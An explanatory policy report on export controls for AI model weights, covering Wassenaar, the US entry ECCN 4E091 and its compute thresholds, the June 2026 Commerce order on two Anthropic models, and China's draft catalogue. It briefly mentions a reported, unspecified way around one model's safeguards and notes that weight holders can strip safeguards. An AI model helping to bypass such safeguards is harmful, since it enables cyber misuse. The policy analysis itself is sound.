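# Export controls on AI model weights: the US attempts, the Wassenaar Arrangement and the objections

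## How export control lists work and where model weights fit

Model weights are the numerical parameters, set by training, that determine a model's outputs. A developer first writes the model's architecture in code, but before training the program outputs only nonsense. Training runs large amounts of data through it while an algorithm adjusts the weights until the outputs become useful. For the most capable models, this takes thousands of specialised chips and several months. The trained weights are stored in a file, and anyone who copies the file has the model. Most customers never need the file, because they send questions to the developer's servers, which hold the weights and return answers.

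Export controls are laws that require a government licence before certain items leave a country. Apart from arms, they cover dual-use items, meaning goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The debate about model weights is over whether those of the most capable models, and the unpublished know-how to train them, should need a licence too. Unlike a machine tool, which has to be shipped through customs, weights can be sent over a network, and the sender still has them afterwards. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US dual-use export controls, wrote in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) that stolen weights "can be copied and sent anywhere in the world instantaneously", and that after a single diversion it would be difficult to stop them spreading further. A control on weights therefore has to work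 before the first copy gets out, because there is very little to seize later.

### The Wassenaar Arrangement

Much of what Western governments control as exports comes from lists they write together. The main forum for conventional arms and dual-use items is the Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced COCOM, a Cold War committee of 17 states that kept strategic goods from the communist bloc. The Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) lists 42 participating states, including the United States, Russia, India, Japan, South Korea, Turkey, the United Kingdom and most of the European Union, but not China.

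The members decide by consensus, according to *Wassenaar Arrangement*, a profile by the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative. One objection is enough to keep an item off the control lists, and Russia has blocked new entries this way. An Experts Group works on the lists, and a plenary, normally held each December in Vienna, adopts the changes. The yearly changes tend to be narrow and technical. In December 2025 the plenary revised entries on lasers, imaging sensors, seabed surveying equipment and parachutes, and dropped certain temperature sensors and underwater lights that no longer had military significance. In 2020 the pandemic stopped the meetings, and the 2019 lists stayed in force.

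The Wassenaar Arrangement is a voluntary association without a treaty or a means of enforcement, so a new entry agreed in Vienna binds a state's exporters only when that state writes it into its own law. The United States has committed to controlling everything on the lists, a commitment BIS restated in the Federal Register's *Export Administration Regulations Implementation of Wassenaar Arrangement 2019 Plenary Decisions* (2021). Global Affairs Canada, the foreign ministry, adds the entries to a national Export Control List. The EU puts them in an annex to its dual-use regulation, the European Commission's *List of dual-use items referred to in Article 3 of this Regulation* (2025), which applies directly in every member state.

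Putting Wassenaar decisions into law takes time. The US rule just mentioned appeared in March 2021 and implemented decisions from December 2019. The EU annex of November 2025 adopted the Wassenaar lists of 5 December 2024 about eleven months later, according to the *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025). Such a delay hardly matters for parachutes, but it might for AI. When BIS planned its chip quotas in early 2025, it treated twelve months as roughly one generation of models. By that measure, a threshold agreed in Vienna would reach EU law almost a generation late, not counting the time spent negotiating it.

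### From a list entry to a licence

An entry on the American list, the Commerce Control List, can create a duty to ask permission before exporting an item. Each entry has an Export Control Classification Number, or ECCN. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Definitions of Terms* uses 2A226 as an example. The "2" stands for the category of materials processing and the "A" for equipment. The entry covers valves with a nominal size of 5 mm or more and a bellows seal, made of or lined with aluminium, nickel or certain of their alloys. List writers like measurable properties such as these, which separate sensitive items from ordinary ones and which an engineer can check with a ruler and a data sheet.

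The list has ten categories, from nuclear materials to propulsion, and each contains the same five groups: equipment, test and production equipment, materials, software (D) and technology (E). The last two groups cover the intangible items that go with the hardware.

An exporter works through an entry in order:

1. Find the ECCN that describes the item, if there is one.
2. Read the entry's reasons for control, such as national security, regional stability or nuclear nonproliferation.
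3. Check each reason against the destination, usually on a country chart. The same valve may need a licence for one country and none for another.
4. See whether a licence exception applies, which lets the export go ahead under stated conditions.
5. If none does, apply to BIS, which judges the application under a policy that may lean towards approval or towards denial.

An item that no entry describes can usually be exported without a licence, unless its destination, recipient or intended use is separately restricted. BIS's short-lived entry for model weights, ECCN 4E091, had a regional-stability control that covered every destination.

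### Software or technology?

The Wassenaar lists have no entry for model weights, but weights can still fall under them indirectly, through the software and technology controls attached to listed items. In a 2026 analysis, Kolja Brockmann of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) concluded that AI models may count as either "software" or "technology", depending on the case.

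Neither "software" nor "technology" was defined with model weights in mind. The US rules define software as a collection of programs fixed in a tangible medium, and a program as a sequence of instructions that a computer can execute. Weights are numbers that the instructions operate on, so weights alone fit the definition badly, although a working model includes both. In 2025, BIS described AI models as "software programs" but classified their weights as technology.

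Wassenaar defines "technology" as specific information necessary for the development, production or use of a product, and divides it into technical data and technical assistance. Examples of technical data include blueprints, diagrams, "models, formulae, tables" and manuals. "Models" here presumably means engineering models, but SIPRI reads the passage as broad enough that it could conceivably cover trained AI models, algorithms and training data. Technical assistance covers instruction, skills, training and working knowledge, according to the wording reproduced in Privacy International's *Open-source software*. A technology control is always tied to a particular listed item, and a large language model is not a listed item, so advice on how to train one needs no licence on this ground, even though it closely resembles technical assistance.

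Whether model weights count as software or technology, they have to be connected to something on the control list. Software has to be listed in its own right or be "specially designed or modified" for the development, production or use of a controlled item. Technology has to be "required" for a controlled item.

US law defines "specially designed" in two stages. The first stage catches an item whose properties are peculiarly responsible for the performance or functions described in a list entry, as well as software for use in or with a listed commodity. The second stage releases some of these items, including software that its maker developed for general purposes, with no knowledge that it was for use with a particular commodity or type of commodity, provided that documents from the time of development show this. The Bureau of Industry and Security illustrates the first stage with a garage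 door opener. One ECCN controls devices that set off explosive charges electrically. A garage door opener could send a signal to such a charge, but its range is too short and its encoding too simple for a proper firing device, so it is not specially designed for that purpose.

"Required" technology is only the portion "peculiarly responsible" for reaching the controlled level. For example, a list might control a product if it runs at 400 MHz or above. If production methods A, B and C get a manufacturer to 399 MHz, and adding D and E gets it to 400 MHz, then only D and E are "required" and need a licence, even though all five go into making the controlled product.

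Two hypothetical models illustrate these tests. The first is a general-purpose language model that a company trains on a broad range of text and code. Engineers at a foreign missile factory want a copy to help with their programming. The company's design papers and marketing plans from the time show that it had no missile in mind when it built the model, so the general-purpose release applies. Like methods A, B and C, the model is not "required", because the factory could meet the missile's listed performance without it, though more slowly.

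An arms manufacturer trains the second model on thousands of labelled infrared images of warships, which it commissioned, to steer an anti-ship missile towards a chosen part of the hull. The missile is on the munitions list, which has its own entries for software and technology. The developers built the model for one listed weapon, and the homing function depends on the weights, so the weights would probably meet either test. Exporting them would then need a licence, as exporting the seeker head would.

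The first result is open to challenge. Under the US definition, "required" technology may be shared by different products, so a model is not exempt just because it has many uses. If a general-purpose model were the only thing that allowed a manufacturer to go from 399 to 400 MHz, someone could argue that it counted as method D. But the exporter probably would not know this, and a regulator would struggle to prove it. There are also cases in between, such as when a customer trains a general-purpose model further on military data. US rules treat a modified design as a new item, so the tuned weights might well need a licence even if the original did not.

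SIPRI suggests looking for evidence of a model's purpose at each stage of development. Basic learning algorithms have so many applications that they would mostly fail the "required" test even when the finished model passes it. Training data is better evidence, because people select, structure and label it with a goal in mind. Many arms producers prepare or commission their own data, which makes the resulting model's purpose easier to establish. This method works well for the warship network but helps little with an off-the-shelf model that ends up in a military system. Brockmann thinks extending the controls to every widely applicable model would seriously disrupt AI development and trade.

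Both tests depend on a tie to a particular listed item, and neither measures how capable a model is. A model that helps a little with a hundred listed items but is peculiar to none of them meets neither test, however powerful it becomes. People who worry about the most capable models see this as the main gap in the present lists, which is why proposals to control weights usually start with a dedicated entry.

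SIPRI also found that some states interpret "specially designed or modified" more strictly than others, and that many are unsure how the shared standards apply to AI models at all. A developer with offices in two member states could therefore need a licence for a file in one state but not in the other. Wassenaar has no body that could resolve such differences.

Two exemptions remove much material from the controls before these tests apply. The public-domain exemption generally covers software and information that anyone can obtain without restriction. The exemption for basic scientific research covers information from work done mainly to learn about fundamental principles or observable facts, without a specific practical aim. People disagree about how far these exemptions should protect openly released weights and published AI research.

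### Unlisted items and invisible transfers

An unlisted item can still need a licence because of its destination or intended use. These "catch-all" controls apply to unlisted software and technology destined for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their delivery systems, or for a military end use in a country under a UN arms embargo. States write their own versions of these controls into national law. According to a notice in the Official Journal of the European Union (2026), Bulgaria requires an authorisation for unlisted dual-use items if the export meets the conditions of any of four articles of the EU regulation.

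Catch-all controls cover general-purpose models, which the list-based tests mostly don't. Under a catch-all, the missile factory in the example might be refused its copy if it were in an embargoed country. But a catch-all depends on somebody knowing the end use, and it doesn't cover a sale to an ordinary foreign company whose copy later ends up with someone else. Refusals are also easier to justify for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, because treaties establish when a licensing officer should refuse. SIPRI points out that states have still not agreed which conventional military uses of AI call for particular restraint.

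US law treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, known as a deemed export. If a model's weights count as controlled technology, giving a foreign colleague in California access to them can need a licence. The classification matters because the rule does not cover compiled software. AI companies employ many foreign researchers, and in 2025 BIS reduced the rule's effect by exempting staff of companies headquartered in the United States or in a set of partner countries.

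Enforcement is the weak point of these controls. The law has covered electronic transfers for some time, and a 2016 BIS rule in the Federal Register clarified how the agency's controls apply to technology and software sent or stored electronically. But such transfers are hard to detect. Customs officers can open a crate, whereas an upload looks like any other traffic, so authorities have to rely on investigations and on specialised audits that use digital forensics to find violations after the fact. Most of the work therefore falls to the exporter, who has to classify the model, control access to the files and keep records. SIPRI adds that some companies and researchers may not realise that they are exporters.

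## The US controls of 2025 and 2026

The United States has used export law on AI models twice. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS added an entry for model weights, ECCN 4E091, to its control list. The entry applied to any model above a compute threshold but did not restrict online access. It was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which also required licences for advanced AI chips worldwide. In June 2026 the Trump administration sent one company a letter about two models. The letter set no threshold and shut down online access for everyone.

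### Why BIS wanted to control weights

Developers build safeguards into their products so that a chatbot refuses to help make a chemical weapon, for example. The Bureau of Industry and Security argued that anyone who holds the weights can remove these safeguards more easily and keeps the model's full capabilities permanently. The agency worried about weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, military uses and mass surveillance. It also thought weights were the right part of a model to control. Developers often publish the architecture, or a rival can work it out, but producing comparable weights takes thousands of advanced chips. The rule covered both weights and chips because an adversary denied one could otherwise have gone after the other.

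BIS assumed that foreign models would keep improving and did not expect to contain these capabilities permanently. It wanted each new generation to spread in stages, leaving time to study the risks before the weights went abroad.

### What ECCN 4E091 covered

The entry covered the weights of any AI model trained with 10^26 or more operations. Companies already stored the weights of smaller models around the world, and foreign developers offered similar ones, so BIS thought a lower threshold would achieve little. Government experts believed that the next generation of models, at about 10^26 operations, would make dangerous activities significantly easier.

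BIS illustrated how to count operations using a model with a single densely connected layer. For each data point, training uses two operations per parameter to compute the model's output and four to compute how the weights should change. Training N parameters on D data points therefore takes 6ND operations. By the same formula, training a model with one trillion parameters on 50 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read) takes 6 × 10^12 × 5 × 10^13 = 3 × 10^26 operations, three times the threshold.

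Fine-tuning and other later training counted towards the total, but collecting and selecting the data did not. BIS also anticipated that developers might avoid the rule by keeping a large model at home and exporting a smaller one trained on its outputs. If more than ten per cent of the training used unpublished data from a single model, the exporter had to add the operations used to generate that data. If the larger model's weights were unpublished, the exporter also had to add the operations used to train it.

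The entry did not cover published weights, no matter how much compute was used to train them. BIS judged that the benefits of open-weight models outweighed their risks for the time being, and it knew of none trained with more than 10^26 operations.

The entry also excluded some closed-weight models, because there is little reason to steal weights that are worse than those anyone can download. Exporters had to estimate how many operations it would take to match the best open-weight model on widely used benchmarks, using the most efficient published training methods. If the estimate was 2 × 10^26, a closed model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 operations needed no licence. The test compared training compute, although BIS described it as an exclusion for closed models less powerful than the best open one. A company that had used a lot of compute to train a poor model inefficiently could therefore still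 have needed a licence to export it.

A company might also download an open-weight model, train it further and keep the result private. The entry did not cover such a model unless the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 per cent of the operations needed to match the best open model, whichever was higher. In the example above, the company could have added up to 5 × 10^25 operations. BIS's explanatory preamble gave the fixed figure as 2 × 10^25, but the entry has 2.5 × 10^25, a quarter of the original threshold.

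US rules can also cover goods made abroad with American technology, through foreign direct product rules. BIS wrote one for weights, which in effect treated them as the product of the data centre where they were trained. If a French developer had trained a qualifying model in France on chips subject to US controls, it would have needed to follow US rules when sending the weights to another country. This requirement would still have applied if the developer had later fine-tuned the model on other chips.

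### Who could receive the weights

Exporting covered weights required a licence for every destination, but License Exception AIA (Artificial Intelligence Authorization) exempted most transfers to allies. It was open to companies headquartered in the United States or in 18 partners, including Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Germany and the United Kingdom, if any ultimate parent company was also based in one of these places. These companies could hold the weights anywhere except Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, such as China.

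They also had to store the weights securely, under conditions set out in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an archived copy of the regulation. An accredited outside assessor had to certify every year that the data centre met a high US government security standard. The core server areas could not have windows, and the weights had to be on devices that no other organisation used. The operator had to vet staff with unescorted access and exclude anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of an embargoed country.

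Operators also had to limit how fast data could leave. If an interface's normal output rate was high enough for someone to extract the weights within six months, the operator had to restrict access to a narrow, well-secured API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send requests to a model. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. Someone could copy it in six months at about 127 kilobytes per second, which is much slower than an ordinary home internet connection.

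For example, suppose a US company has a closed model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, and no open-weight model is good enough to exclude it from the entry. The company considers five places to send the weights:

| Recipient | Result under ECCN 4E091 |
| --- | --- |
| A Japanese firm in Japan | No licence application, if the storage meets the conditions |
| The same firm's data centre in Brazil | No licence application, if the storage meets the conditions |
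| A Brazilian firm | Licence needed, with a presumption of denial |
| A Chinese firm | Licence needed, with a presumption of denial |
| A public website | Outside the controls, so no licence needed |

The recipient's headquarters mattered more than where the weights were stored. The Brazilian firm would have faced the same presumption of denial even if it had kept the weights in Tokyo. It also faced the same policy as the Chinese firm, although BIS treated Brazil and China very differently on chips.

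A developer that needed a licence to send the file to São Paulo could post it online without one, and the Chinese firm could then download it. In practice, BIS was relying on companies not to give away models that had cost them a great deal to train.

The rule added no restrictions on access through an API, so the Brazilian firm could have used the same model over the internet as long as the weights stayed on the developer's servers. BIS considered this an advantage, since people abroad could benefit from a model without being able to copy it.

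### Whether compute was a good measure

BIS defended a count of operations as a reasonable proxy for what a model can do, though not a direct measure, because more compute generally produces a better model for a fixed architecture. The count also has practical advantages over benchmark results. Developers set a compute budget before training starts, so they know early whether they will need a licence. Benchmark results are available only after training, and a developer can tune a model to do well or badly on them.

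But architectures and training methods change. BIS acknowledged that unpublished improvements let closed-weight developers get more capability from the same compute. A model trained efficiently with 9 × 10^25 operations could be better than one trained with 10^26 and still fall outside the entry. This problem would have grown, because the threshold could rise as open models improved but was not supposed to fall as training methods improved. The count also excluded the computation a model uses while answering, although many models do better when they spend longer on a problem.

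Specialised models are even harder to cover this way. One of BIS's examples of a dangerous model was trained on data about chemical compounds or biological sequences. Such a model could be far smaller than a general-purpose language model, and the entry would not have covered it.

These are good reasons not to treat 10^26 as a lasting boundary between safe and dangerous models. The threshold was more defensible as a first filter in early 2025, because it covered the largest general-purpose models and left nearly all other developers unaffected. It would have needed regular revision, and BIS said it would consider better measures as they became available.

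### The end of the AI Diffusion Rule

The entry was never tested in practice. BIS published the rule on 15 January 2025 and gave exporters until 15 May to comply. On 13 May, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule. The department said the rule "would have stifled American innovation", according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

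The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took another eighteen months to formally rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). That document took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS wrote that it had never enforced the rule and was rescinding the worldwide chip requirement along with the rule's other regulatory changes. Those changes included ECCN 4E091, so the rescission should cover it too. In June 2026, the regulations therefore still contained an unenforced entry for model weights, but the Commerce Department used a different power against Anthropic.

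### The June 2026 letters

Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was the consumer model. Mythos 5 was particularly good at finding software vulnerabilities, and Anthropic had intended it for governments and selected companies, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

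On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter. BIS uses these letters to tell one company that it needs a licence for a particular item or transaction, and the requirement applies immediately, without a public comment period. Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere without a licence and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reposted Bloomberg story. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, whom the 2025 rule would largely have exempted.

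Rozenshtein (2026) explained in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that Anthropic had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality. Within hours, the company turned both models off for everyone, including Americans.

The dispute was about a reported way around Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated it. He said it could help someone make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and had revealed only a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could find. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions. The government published no technical evidence with the order that would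 have let outsiders judge who was right.

Early reports also differed on the legal basis. Before the letter became public, Just Security's lawyers guessed that the Commerce Department had used its powers over weapons of mass destruction. According to *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, the letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, cites two other provisions. One is section 744.22 of the EAR, the US dual-use export regulations, which covers military-intelligence uses and users. The other is 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), which allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

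Neither provision fits the order well. Section 744.22 covers a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the order applied equally to a Canadian nurse and a Russian intelligence officer. Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses he had in mind. In the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four members of Congress asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the statute requires for the emerging-technology provision. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler later told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place and that none was required, S&P Global (2026) reported.

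On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic resume providing Mythos 5 to a list of approved entities without a licence, after the company promised to work with the government on protocols and standards for releases, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The consumer model, Fable 5, remained under export controls. Lutnick withdrew the remaining restrictions on 30 June, 18 days after the first letter, as Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reported. He cited BIS's evaluation of the diversion risks the models "now presented", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

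### Whether using a hosted model is an export

When someone in Paris uses a model hosted in Virginia, the weights stay in Virginia. The June order could apply to ordinary users only if using a hosted model counted as an export of it, or as a "release" of it if the user was a foreign national in the United States.

The Harvard Law Review essay argues that letting someone use a model remotely probably does not count as a release under the export rules. A release has to reveal controlled technology or source code, and BIS explained in 2016 that potential access is not enough. A user of Fable 5 never sees its weights, architecture or code. BIS has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export jurisdiction to foreign remote access. Rozenshtein took this as a sign that the House did not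 think existing law covered such access.

Loveless (2026), in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, writes that the government can answer that export controls have long covered intangible technology and that a frontier model is the kind of dual-use capability they exist to control. According to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*, access to a capability crosses the border even though nobody abroad possesses the technology. If the danger lies in the capability, it may seem arbitrary to regulate the file and ignore its use.

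The government also has a more technical argument based on distillation, in which a foreign laboratory sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. This transfers some of the capability without moving any weights. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek of doing this. The Harvard Law Review essay compares distillation to reverse engineering. A skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct source code from a compiled program, yet the deemed-export rule excludes compiled programs. Access has not normally counted as a release just because someone could extract something with a lot of work.

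Under the law as it stood in June 2026, the case against treating ordinary use as an export looks stronger. BIS's 2025 rule supports that reading, since it left API access unrestricted and dealt with distillation by counting the larger model's compute towards the smaller one. The government had a better case on employees who handle the weights directly, because giving them access probably is a release. But enforcing the order against them could have excluded some of the researchers needed to fix the safeguards.

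Export law can restrict remote access more easily when a controlled object is abroad. The November 2026 rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or other embargoed countries. BIS can attach the licence to the chips because they are in the foreign data centre, but it has no similar object abroad to license when the model is on a server in Virginia.

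### Controlling outputs instead of weights

The main argument for controlling a model's outputs rather than its weights is that a person planning a cyberattack with a hosted model needs only its answers. Rozenshtein suggests that the existing rules might already allow such controls, because an answer could count as "technology" if it contained information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. Showing that the technology was released would not be difficult either, because the user receives the answer.

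However, this theory does not justify the June order, because Lutnick restricted the models themselves and did not name any category of output or any controlled item that the outputs would help to develop. Most answers from a general-purpose model have nothing to do with controlled items. Banning all of them because a few might help to develop such an item would be another control on potential access.

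A narrower output control would be hard to run through licences. The provider does not know what an answer will contain until the model has produced it, and BIS cannot review millions of answers a day. In practice the provider would have to filter the answers, and the government would have to decide whether the filters were good enough. Anthropic and the government disagreed on that factual question in June.

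Filters also work only while the provider controls the model. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without the filters, and rules about the provider's outputs would not help. For a hosted model, output controls address the likely misuse more directly, but the weights still need to be kept secure.

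## Adding weights or training know-how to shared lists

A licence requirement in one country does not stop a buyer from going to a supplier in another. Suppose BIS had enforced ECCN 4E091 and refused a licence to send a model to a firm in Brazil. The firm could have asked a foreign developer for a similar model. The US rule applied to foreign developers only if they had trained on chips subject to US controls. The American company would have lost a customer, and the Brazilian firm would still have had a model, though perhaps a slightly worse one.

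*Kevin Wolf Testimony*, a statement by a former US export control official, uses "effective" to mean limiting the flow of a technology to China "from whatever source". How much of a technology still reaches China under a national control depends on how good the other sources are. If the best foreign model is a year behind, the control can still delay access by about a year. That delay matters less as foreign models improve. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that Chinese models have gained ground abroad since early 2025 through lower prices and better capabilities.

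The same loophole exists inside the European Union. If only one member state controls an item, a company can move it freely to another and export it from there. Valdis Dombrovskis, then vice-president of the European Commission, used this argument for a single EU list, according to *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS.

### What US law requires

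Section 1758 of the US Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which FindLaw reproduces, requires the government to seek shared controls on "emerging and foundational technologies" that an interagency process has identified as essential to national security. The agencies must consider how far other countries have developed a technology, how a control would affect its development in the United States, and whether a control would limit its spread. They must also let the public comment.

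The Commerce Department then controls the technologies the process has identified, and the Secretary of State "shall propose" adding them to the lists of the relevant multilateral regimes. The section sets no deadline for making the proposal. If a regime has not added a technology within three years of the proposal, the head of the responsible US agency may decide whether national security justifies keeping the US control.

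Lutnick's June 2026 letter to Anthropic relied on this section's power to impose interim controls. That power and the duty to propose a shared control both apply only to technologies that the interagency process has identified. If the technology in Anthropic's two models qualified for interim controls, the State Department should also have proposed that a regime control it. But the BIS head said there was no interagency review, so unless an earlier review had identified the technology, it is hard to see how the power applied.

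The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Emerging Technology Division* page lists the controls made under section 1758, and neither the June order nor ECCN 4E091 is among them. Of the 46 multilateral controls listed, 31 came from the Australia Group, which deals with chemical and biological weapons, and 15 from Wassenaar, most recently in August 2022. Some of the Wassenaar controls cover software, but only narrow types. One covers programs for designing chips with a particular transistor structure, and another covers software that gets a microcomputer working again within a millisecond of an electromagnetic pulse.

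The page also lists a single unilateral control, on software that trains neural networks. The United States proposed it at Wassenaar without success.

### ECCN 0D521

In January 2020 BIS began controlling software "specially designed" for training a deep convolutional neural network, a type of network often used on images, to analyse geospatial imagery automatically. Such software could help an analyst find every vehicle of a certain type in a large set of satellite pictures. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) sets out four criteria, all of which a program had to meet:

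1. It has a graphical interface in which the user identifies objects in images and point clouds (sets of points with coordinates), to collect positive and negative examples of the object of interest.
2. It adjusts the positive examples for differences in scale, colour and rotation.
3. It trains the network to detect the object from both sets of examples.
4. It uses the trained network to find the object in geospatial imagery, by matching rotational patterns.

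The entry would not have covered a similar program that ran from a command line, with no graphical interface. It covered the training software but not the weights that software produced. BIS left the corresponding entry for technology, 0E521, empty, so the control did not cover the know-how for writing such a program.

Within these limits, the control required a licence for every destination except Canada, and the only licence exception was for the US government. *A look at new limits on geospatial imagery software*, written by lawyers for Law360, told companies that worked with such software to classify it immediately.

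BIS placed this control in a temporary series of entries that it had created in 2012 for sensitive items that no existing entry described. An item stays in the series for one year. BIS can extend that twice, by a year each time, but only if the United States has submitted a proposal to the relevant regime. BIS said in the 2020 rule that the government planned to submit a proposal to the Wassenaar Arrangement.

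The government submitted its proposal within the first year. Wassenaar did not formally meet in 2020 because of the pandemic, so the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the control in January 2021. The members held only limited talks that year and did not discuss the proposal enough, according to the bureau's *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022). BIS then extended the control again, to 6 January 2023, to allow another attempt in 2022.

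That attempt also failed. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the United States "did not obtain consensus" and the control expired in January 2023. The software moved to EAR99, the category for items that are subject to the US regulations but not on the control list. Most exports in that category need no licence. The head of BIS could have extended the control by finding that this was in the national interest, but let it lapse. In June 2026, BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774* of the regulations still included the expired entry, with its 2023 end date.

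BIS did not say which members objected or why. The pandemic also took up most of the first two years, so the members may have had only one real chance to agree. Still, the software was a much easier case than model weights. It had an obvious military use, few companies made it, and an engineer could check the four criteria by looking at the program. An entry for the weights of general-purpose models would affect far larger businesses and need a threshold that experts already dispute.

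### Intrusion software

Wassenaar members have agreed to broad software controls before. In 2013 they listed items related to network surveillance and "intrusion software", which gets past a computer's defences to extract data or change how programs run. Observers had worried for several years about exports that helped repressive governments monitor their populations. Industry and civil society resisted the controls, and the United States had still not adopted them by March 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service (2019), which advises Congress.

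The entries covered the technology for developing intrusion software and the tools for creating and delivering it. Security researchers objected because they use many of the same techniques to find flaws and get them fixed. A researcher who found a way into a widely used program might have needed a licence to explain it to the foreign company that made the program.

In December 2017 the members exempted technology shared to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to cyber incidents. BIS wrote the controls into US rules in October 2021, almost eight years after the original listing, and added a licence exception for much legitimate security work.

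An entry for AI models that are good at hacking would have a similar problem, because a model like Claude Mythos 5 is useful both to attackers and to companies checking their own code. Wassenaar members could write exemptions for defenders from the start this time, but licensing officers would still have to tell defenders from attackers.

### Proposals for AI entries

Public proposals for an AI entry on shared control lists are much less specific than ECCN 4E091 was. CSIS mentioned an effort to bring "highly advanced artificial intelligence applications" into the Wassenaar framework, but did not say which governments were behind it or what the entry would cover.

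SIPRI suggests a narrower approach, in which states would add particular sensitive technologies, such as facial recognition systems, to the Wassenaar or EU lists and include technical parameters in the related software and technology controls. Weights could then be controlled through their connection to a listed item. If an entry covered facial recognition systems above a certain accuracy, for example, an exporter could ask whether a model's weights were needed to reach that accuracy. Brockmann also wants governments to publish guidance on how they interpret the existing tests and to say which end uses should trigger controls, such as integration into fully autonomous weapons. Governments could also extend their military end-use controls to more high-risk destinations and users.

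These changes would help a company that sells a specialised model but would do little about the most capable general-purpose models, which are the reason most people want a weights control. Neither CSIS nor SIPRI mentions a government that has formally proposed listing those models' weights. However, Wassenaar members negotiate in private, so a state could have done so without announcing it.

The most recent government draft is for China's national list. On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries jointly proposed, in *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), adding 23 AI technologies to the country's catalogue of technologies whose export it prohibits or restricts. The additions concern large models, AI agents, computing clusters and information processing. The public could comment until 15 November. Until the final version takes effect, exporters have to register before they transfer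 ownership of a listed technology abroad or license it for use there, and also if a foreign entity takes over the technology's owner.

AsiaOne reported that the draft covers deploying models abroad if they contain restricted technology, but not access through APIs, websites or apps. The draft also excludes technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers. ECCN 4E091 likewise did not cover API access or published weights. The two governments separately set similar limits, which might make a common control easier to draft. Agreeing to one would be much harder, since each country is partly trying to keep its technology from the other. They would also have to negotiate outside Wassenaar, because China is not a member.

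### Why know-how is harder to list

Weights are stored in a file that the developer can secure, and the developer can check how much compute went into training them. Training know-how includes code and written instructions, but much of it is what engineers remember about which settings work and which expensive mistakes to avoid. An engineer who moves from San Francisco to Paris takes this knowledge along without sending anything. A valuable tip may take only one spoken sentence to pass on.

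A second difficulty is that Wassenaar's technology controls have to attach to a listed item, so the members would need an entry for general-purpose models before they could control the know-how for training them. That entry would probably have to list the models as software. BIS classified weights as technology, but it is unclear whether know-how for producing technology could count as technology for a product.

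The threshold in that entry would determine which know-how needed a licence. Suppose Wassenaar listed models trained with 10^26 operations or more. The know-how peculiarly responsible for reaching that level would mostly concern keeping thousands of chips working together on one training run. A method that produced an equally good model with half the compute would not be "required", because nobody needs it to reach 10^26 operations. It would help a developer stay below the threshold, and a rival short of chips would probably want it more than any other method.

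A threshold based on what a model can do would cover such methods better, but the members would have to agree on a test that developers could not easily game.

China's catalogue avoids part of this difficulty because it lists technologies directly. In the solar section of the October draft, the controls start with manufacturing technology and extend to the key equipment that embodies it, the reverse of the Wassenaar order. A government could use this approach in its own law to control training know-how, but it would still have to find out what engineers tell each other.

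### Getting past Russia's veto

Any new Wassenaar entry needs Russia's consent. Since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, governments and industry groups have complained that it is very hard to add new technologies to the lists. The members did agree on changes in 2022, which the United States adopted through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of 2022 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions and Request for Comments* (2023), and on more in 2025. But Russia can refuse anything it thinks would harm its economic or security interests, and a control designed to preserve a Western lead in AI would be an obvious candidate for refusal.

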